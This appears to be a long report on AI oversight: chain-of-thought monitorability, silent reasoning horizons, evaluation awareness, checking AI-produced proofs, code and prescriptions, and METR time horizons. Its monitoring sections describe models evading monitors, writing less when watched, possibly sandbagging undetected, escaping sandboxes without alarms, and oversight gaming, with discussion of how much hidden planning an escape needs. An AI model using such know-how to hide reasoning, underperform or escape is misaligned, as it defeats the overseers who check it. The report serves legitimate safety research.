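AISI's most systematic study of these risks is *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, governments, non-profit organisations and universities. *Loss of Oversight* uses "oversight" narrowly, to mean the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties.

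They identify more than twenty *degradation pathways*, or ways this ability could get worse. Some concern the chain of thought, while others would affect different kinds of evidence. Models might recognise tests and behave differently in them, which would undermine audits. They might store memories as lists of numbers instead of text. They might also keep learning between sessions after release, so the model in use would differ somewhat from the one people had tested.

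Taylor and colleagues rate the main pathways for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. Severity is how badly a pathway would undermine one source of evidence. The highest rating means substantial damage with no clear fallback, but not necessarily a disaster. The ratings are judgements, not measured frequencies. Taylor and colleagues explicitly exclude substantially superhuman systems, which would be the hardest to oversee, so a low rating offers no reassurance about those systems.

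The conclusion that oversight will probably degrade unless people intervene can hold even if no single pathway is likely. Twenty independent pathways with a 10% chance each would give an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one occurs. The real pathways are surely not independent, since larger training runs and more capable models drive several of them, so a long list is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

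The experts disagreed about four questions in particular:

- **Will models that reason internally replace those that reason in text?** If so, one of the strongest current sources of evidence disappears.
- **Is it enough to watch actions and block or reverse suspicious ones?** If it is, developers need less evidence that the model itself is well behaved.
- **Do *honeypots* provide meaningful evidence?** These are staged opportunities to misbehave, and the answer affects how much weight a clean result before release should carry.
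- **Does training a model to be honest or transparent carry over to real use?** The model might be candid only in situations like those it met in training.

The second disagreement probably matters most for how alarmed to be about losing readable chains of thought, because that loss would be only an inconvenience if watching actions were enough. In the sabotage test, a monitor that could read only actions missed almost half of the cases. This suggests that watching actions isn't enough yet, at least when the harmful actions are not obvious.

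AISI judged that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". But it warned that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that monitoring relies on, so some could be lost without anyone noticing.

### Problems solved without written reasoning

AISI has since been tracking some of those properties in its pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of them are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

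One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. Difficulty is measured by how long a strong competition student would need to solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

This is a kind of *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long skilled people need for it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) put the horizon without written reasoning at about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and found that it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Going from 6 minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings, which would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace.

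The exact figure is uncertain. AISI's first estimate for Astra, made in limited time before the September release, was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's result might be inflated because its training data could have included similar problems.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks covering many kinds of task and estimated a similar horizon, probably 15–40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to show where its ability runs out. For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, a curve fitted to the real results gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, all with a score of zero, reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. Dropping the benchmarks that Astra had nearly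 mastered gave 9 minutes. All three estimates are well above GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, but the choice between them depends largely on assumptions about untested tasks.

The horizon also varies between tasks. It was about 24 minutes on competition mathematics and about 15 seconds on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. All these estimates are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, the overall horizon falls from 40 minutes to about a minute and a half, so a model that needed to get a hidden plan right at the first attempt could rely on much less silent reasoning.

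Readers of the estimate disagreed about how worrying it was. One argued that a person needs only a few minutes to think about whether to escape and how to start without arousing suspicion, and that a model could silently do this much thinking repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for beating good monitors if companies are reasonably competent, but found the trend extremely concerning. The two views fit different kinds of harm, since a campaign lasting weeks would need a great deal of planning but a single damaging action may need very little.

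### Keeping content out of the reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning could still leave out the incriminating parts. AISI asked models to keep specified content out of their chains of thought. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models given explicit instructions and has no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

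OpenAI calls a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning *chain-of-thought controllability*. Its test suite has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain keyword. In March 2026 OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Many of the models noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but still didn't comply. OpenAI welcomed the low rates as a sign that models would also be poor at disguising their reasoning.

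Six months later, the findings were different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, compares three OpenAI models on chains of thought of similar length, 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words).

| Model | Instructions followed in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

AISI's own version of the test gave higher figures, 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for Astra, but the increase was also large.

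In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything except the question. The two older models discussed the instruction and then the answer in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly. It could think about something else because it did not need the reasoning to find the answer. The ability to control reasoning and the ability to answer without it, which AISI and OpenAI measure separately, can therefore reinforce each other.

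### Why these are only proxies

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI investigated where both abilities come from. It looked at pretraining, architecture, *reinforcement learning* (training that rewards a model for good results) and training on text written by other models.

Its measure of pretraining quality is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of pᵢ at each of N positions, then

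perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

OpenAI found that lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

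If that is right, the problem will be hard to avoid, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A developer can stop grading the chain of thought, but it could hardly stay competitive if it stopped improving its models' predictions. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all the leading companies to publish their own evidence.

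The earlier *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale it examined. Both results can be true, because the earlier study measured how much monitors detected and the later one measured an ability that could help a model avoid detection.

OpenAI describes the two measures as imperfect proxies. One shows how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down, and the other shows how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Neither shows whether a model would use these abilities without being told to, or whether a monitor would then miss the result. For example, a model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still write its reasoning out, and a model that keeps a word out of its reasoning may still reveal what it is doing through its later actions.

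The proxies can also miss real losses in monitorability. If a model's reasoning drifted into private shorthand, monitors would understand less of it even if neither score changed. AISI noticed a mild form of this in Astra. Its reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, but was generally still possible to follow. AISI had not yet been able to test Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

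### Direct tests of GPT-6 Astra

A more direct approach is to give a monitor a record of a model's work and ask what the model did. OpenAI did this with the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which come in three types. In the first, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the answer. In the second, the monitor has to identify the steps a model took on a problem with few possible solutions. In the third, it has to predict a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests.

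The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

| What the monitor can read | Score for GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
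| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI states that Astra's monitorability has decreased. Most of the decrease comes from shorter chains of thought, which often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. Most of the gap closes when the chains of thought are longer. This does not happen on two tests, because Astra gives a reason that seems independent of the influence the monitor is meant to detect. OpenAI does not treat the vaguer wording it found in another test as proof of deliberate concealment.

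The improvement in the second row is only partly good news. On some tests, Astra was more open in its final answers about what had influenced them. On another, which instructed both models to carry out a secret task, Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding what it had done.

OpenAI also told Astra to evade monitors, and it succeeded more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most worryingly, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly tried *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. When told to, Astra could also make itself less monitorable on a monitorability test, but it couldn't make itself more monitorable. A future model could therefore distort the scores that researchers use to track monitorability.

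Overseers outside the company receive summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

AISI's December study reports a similar trend across developers. In simulated tests of whether models could leave a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, recent models more often did so without setting off an alarm than earlier ones. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than previous versions, 凤凰网 reports.

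### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that models behave much as they would in real use. That assumption is less safe when a model recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be in an evaluation. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

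The 96% figure shows that the model can tell tests from real work only if the same thought occurs to it much less often in ordinary use. If the rate in ordinary use were 90%, the thought would be only 1.07 times as common in tests and would carry almost no information. If the rate were 5%, the thought would be about 19 times as common in tests, and good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

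Noticing a test is also different from exploiting it. OpenAI uses *metagaming* for a model's reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor it, and *oversight gaming* for cases in which the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. Researchers can count only the metagaming that appears in the chain of thought, so the count could fall as models write less there, even if they suspect tests just as often.

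An OpenAI experiment suggests that awareness of monitoring can change a model's behaviour. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and, in some runs, mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and that monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks. This is more troubling than the results in which Astra evaded monitors on instruction, though Astra was still following orders to attack.

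### What monitors still catch

In the same honeypot experiment, a monitor that could see everything, including actions, caught every attack. Monitors with full access also did well in several of OpenAI's other tests, catching nearly all successful sabotage in one and all of it in another. Most of these tasks involved actions that are hard to explain away, so the results are weaker evidence of how well monitors catch subtler misconduct.

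Misbehaviour that requires long reasoning also remains hard to hide. OpenAI asked Astra to do ordinary programming while secretly solving mathematics problems that it could not solve without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. These results fit AISI's sandbox tests, in which the monitor detected almost all escapes that required the most complex actions. But this protection could shrink as models become able to do more tasks without writing out long reasoning.

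A model can be harder to monitor and still behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. However, flags count only what monitors detect, so a model that is harder to monitor would receive fewer even if it behaved no better. OpenAI also reports that Astra did better on separate tests of whether it respects security restrictions and stays within its authorised scope, which makes a real improvement more plausible. But monitoring is meant partly to check claims of good behaviour, so it is a problem when a model becomes harder to monitor as its reported behaviour improves, especially if developers cite monitoring as evidence in their safety cases.

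Developers can recover some monitorability at extra cost. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. This substitution does not work for the hardest tasks, because no smaller model can match the strongest one at full effort. Guan and colleagues also improved detection by asking the model follow-up questions and showing its new reasoning to the monitor.

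Methods that read activations could eventually reduce the dependence on text. The simplest is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to predict a single property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. Developers have started to use probes in some products, according to *Loss of Oversight*, but more advanced techniques are still experimental and not ready for broad safety-critical use. Pachocki hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal computations and to combine them with chain-of-thought monitoring. When Astra was released, The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitorability at OpenAI, wrote on X that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute".

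## Cases of human review at volume: proofs, code and prescriptions

Monitoring can show whether a system is misbehaving, but someone also has to judge whether its work is right. Judging work can be much easier than producing it, depending on the task. For example, it takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. In 2026 mathematicians and software engineers had to decide whether to accept AI work that was too long for them to read in full. If AI systems wrote more prescriptions than physicians had time to review, the physicians would face a similar decision.

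### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that wherever this function equals zero, apart from some well-understood "trivial" cases, the input has a real part of exactly ½. Mathematicians tried to prove it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge published a four-page note and source code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. There was no paper, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

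The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has about 17 million lines of code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 23 years to finish. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts vet, certified the proof within a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checking program took 28 minutes and another took just over three minutes.

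The communities used four criteria that the mathematics blog Xena had published eight days before the proof appeared, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

For the fourth, they used several independently written checkers. This was sensible because Lean had recently had a soundness bug, which could let it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

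This kind of oversight works even if the overseer doesn't trust the author. A checker applies the same fixed rules to every step, so a deceptive author has no advantage over an honest one unless all the checkers share a flaw. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose proof was being checked. That would be a serious conflict of interest in most settings, but it matters much less here because Sutherland published the files and commands, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

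Overseers need enough computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at an earlier 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent a machine that could compile it. A regulator in the same position would depend on the company it was supposed to check.

### What people still have to read

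A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but only a person can confirm that the statement means what was intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, the statement is short:

If ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s other than 1 and the negative even integers, then the real part of s is ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* works through Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis clause by clause. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The clause s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. An early formal version left this clause out, and it took expert readers, two mathematicians, to notice. The omission turned out to be harmless, but if the assigned value had happened to be 0, that version would have been false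 for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

Xena gives a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem with a similar mistake. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The formal version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can prove a false statement, so this mistake would eventually show up. A formal statement that was accidentally too easy would be worse, because it could have a valid proof, which every checker would accept.

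The Riemann release proves five theorems, including versions of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. A person has to read only about twenty lines to know what the theorems say, because Mathlib already had definitions that people had checked. By contrast, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof succeeds, since most random mistakes would make the theorem false. However, this would not protect against someone who deliberately made the statement too easy.

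On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed every check the next day. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in 26 working days, though not necessarily understand it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers with help from three AI systems. By 22 November the guide had 265 pages but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the result was true before they had a complete explanation they could follow.

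### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all by an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A reviewer who spent only a week on each manuscript would need about 14 years to review them all.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but this does not guarantee that a computer has checked the paper's main claim. Xena found that of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code for around 38 did not even state the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, though a hurried reader could easily assume it did.

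Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). In November, Xena wrote that people had still not answered the four questions for many of the papers, though it had no reason to expect failures. The Riemann proof was far longer, but it was famous enough to attract dozens of volunteers, who went through the same questions in a day. The few people qualified to read the hundreds of less famous results have to divide their attention among them.

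OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

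Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that figure includes only the mistakes that someone found quickly, so it isn't an error rate. The dependent papers also show how one error can spread when an AI system builds on its own results. Reviewers who treated the three papers as independent would have underestimated that risk.

### A rewrite of half a million lines

Skilled engineers can translate a program from one programming language to another, but the work is hard to check, mainly because there is so much of it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so his account is not disinterested.

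The project took 11 days with one engineer supervising. The table shows how fast one person working eight hours every day would have had to read to keep up. For comparison, the last row covers a hypothetical 800,000-line rewrite spread over 100 days.

| Code to read | Lines | Lines per day | Lines per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun, original Zig code | 535,496 | 48,700 | 101 |
| Bun, lines added by the change | Over 1,000,000 | 90,900 | 189 |
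| Hypothetical 100-day rewrite | 800,000 | 8,000 | 17 |

Even 17 lines a minute, or about 1,000 an hour, is too fast a pace of careful review to sustain for several months. If a reviewer covers 400 lines an hour, a million lines would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner supervised the process instead of reading all the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude wrote the new version in about two days. None of it compiled at first, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing about 1,600 errors. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the outputs of the automated workflows and had Claude change the process when something went wrong, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

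Adversarial reviews and an existing test suite provided most of the checking. Every change went through two adversarial reviews, presumably by AI systems, since no person could have kept up. Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions, each checking that the program behaves as expected in some situation. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run against the new version as well as the old one. Willison calls this a crucial enabling factor. Sumner had not expected the experiment to work, but he decided to adopt the new code after it passed a high share of the tests and closely matched the original.

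A rewrite is unusually favourable for review because the old program already shows what the new one should do. Someone who asks an agent for a new program has no such reference, and if the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding of the request can end up in the program and the tests.

### Reviewing prescriptions in stages

A physician can easily read one prescription, but may not have time to read every one that an AI system writes. Suppose a clinic lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit and loosens oversight in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. If the physician can do this work at least as well as the AI, the plan mainly limits the time the physician spends on oversight.

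The physician has different powers at each of the three stages. By reviewing a prescription in advance, the physician can stop a bad one, but a later review can only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started treatment. A physician who checks only a sample may never see that patient's prescription, but can find a problem that affects many people.

The early stages also provide limited evidence about rare errors. If the physician found no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could be as high as 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit would be 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

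How much the weekly sample adds depends on its size. If 1% of all prescriptions have a certain fault, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, rising to 87% over ten weeks. Patients would keep receiving faulty prescriptions in the meantime. The physician may also fail to recognise an error in the sample. For example, if the AI failed to ask about another medicine that a patient was taking, the record might contain no sign of the problem.

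For acne, this may be acceptable if the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, since most mistakes should then do limited harm. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for drugs where a single wrong prescription could kill someone.

### What reviewing agents does to people

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the judgement that these checks depend on. An agent's user is often also its overseer, so the person deciding whether a step is safe also wants the task finished. Reviewers usually see the agent's recommendation before forming their own view, which makes them more likely to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The developers also became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding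 and fixing even simple problems.

Employers could watch for signs that reviewers are losing concentration, such as spending less time on each decision while approving the same share, or spending no longer on complicated actions than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the metric. They also suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, presenting related changes together, and keeping people who benefit from an approval out of the review. Many of these ideas come from research on older forms of automation, and they call for studies that test them on agents.

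One of the three objections the paper responds to is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The first point is persuasive, but the paper also relies on self-reports and the disputed essay-writing study, which don't show that the effects will last.

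Another objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong, can increase unwarranted trust, and do not make reviewers' shifts less exhausting. These are good reasons not to rely on explanations, but they apply less to proof checkers, which do not need a person to stay alert through 17 million lines. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks for properties that require no judgement, and the mathematical cases suggest that, wherever such checks exist, they could matter more than the paper's other recommendations.

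The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are well aligned with what people want. The paper argues that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on users' preferences may not produce them, because people like fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them less sceptical. People would also need some oversight to establish that a system was well aligned.

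### Which work people can still check

A mechanical check can keep up with an AI system because both run at machine speed, but how well it protects depends on what it covers. A proof checker covers every case the theorem describes, while a test suite covers only the situations its writers included. A hostile programmer's code could therefore pass a million tests and still contain a backdoor triggered by an input that none of them uses. Tests are much better evidence against honest mistakes than against deception, so an overseer concerned about deception would need other evidence about the code or the system that wrote it.

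Either kind of check also needs a clear specification. The Riemann hypothesis can be specified in twenty lines, and Bun's old code and tests served as the specification for its rewrite. An instruction to make a hospital run better is too vague for a machine to check, and any measurable substitute, such as shorter waiting times, leaves out things that patients care about.

People can check less when mistakes do little harm or can be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters that Claude ran as an agent. The machine lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console, but the possible losses were small enough that nobody needed to approve each sale in advance. An engineer can usually undo a faulty code change, but not a data leak.

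Some of the most consequential work lacks all of these features. When a government asks for a strategy in a military crisis, or a company asks whether a new AI model is safe to release, no program can verify the answer, people disagree about what a good outcome would be, and a mistake may be permanent. Overseers have to understand the work themselves or use methods such as debate, which have had mixed results. Sometimes they can narrow the task, for example by limiting a prescribing system to a few acne treatments, but the system can then do less of what people wanted from it.

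## Measures of AI capability against human performance

When an AI system's output can't be checked mechanically, its ability relative to the overseer's matters more. The capability ratio is little help with strong systems because it doesn't measure ability above the level of human experts. Some other measures have no maximum score, and others test AI on work that people do for a living. All of these measures become less reliable as AI gets stronger, because fewer test tasks remain difficult and fewer people can grade the answers.

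### How to calculate a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" (METR, 2025) compares AI agents with people on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and software scored the results.

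For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β, where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply p falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then 5^β has to equal 4 (odds of 4 to 1 are 80%), so β is about 0.86. The curve then gives these predictions for tasks as long as four of METR's examples:

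| Task | Time people need | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Work out how to convert data from one format to another | 56 minutes | 64% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 22% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of the task, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended.

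A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may also succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An overseer who knew which tasks were in each group could rely on GPT-5 for the first and keep it away from the second, but the horizon doesn't identify those tasks.

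For work where mistakes have serious consequences, an overseer would want the horizon at 99% success. METR does not publish one, because it would need many more short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the choice of curve. For o3, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 32 seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. On that curve, the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of the 50% horizon. With the same 50% horizon for o3, it gives a 99% horizon of 96 seconds, three times the logistic estimate.

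### Running out of long tasks

A time horizon is well defined only if the test includes tasks that the agent fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The enlarged suite still had few tasks that the newest models could not do.

Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower, a gap equal to roughly two years of progress at the pace from 2019 to early 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months. David Rein of METR called the result "extremely noisy" in a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable on its task suite.

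The choice of curve matters for the 50% horizon too. METR (2026) estimated in March that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Fitting a model's occasional failures on very easy tasks tends to make the logistic curve too shallow. A few hard tasks can also have a large influence on the fit. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but had a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

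METR's newest measurements, from November 2026, use a suite with much longer tasks. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

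The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, which is understandable because timing people on such long tasks would be expensive. Three professional attempts at a task that takes a month (167 working hours) would need about 500 hours of paid work, so five such tasks would need about as many hours as all the timed attempts in the original study combined (2,529). The longer tasks ensure that there are still some the models fail, but they weaken the link to measured human performance that made the time horizon attractive.

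The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so a suite that contains easy ones raises every model's horizon together and leaves the growth rate much the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, while the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

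### Whose time counts?

The people who set METR's human times were skilled but new to the projects they worked on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

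This matters for oversight because the person reviewing an agent's work often knows the project well. A system with a time horizon of 12 hours, based on how long tasks take a contractor, might have a horizon of between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours based on how long they take that reviewer.

The human times also exclude failed attempts. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures would raise the models' horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks would then count as harder for people. Excluding them therefore understates AI capability, although the measure overstates it in another respect.

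Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. They did not find that agents improved more slowly on the messier tasks.

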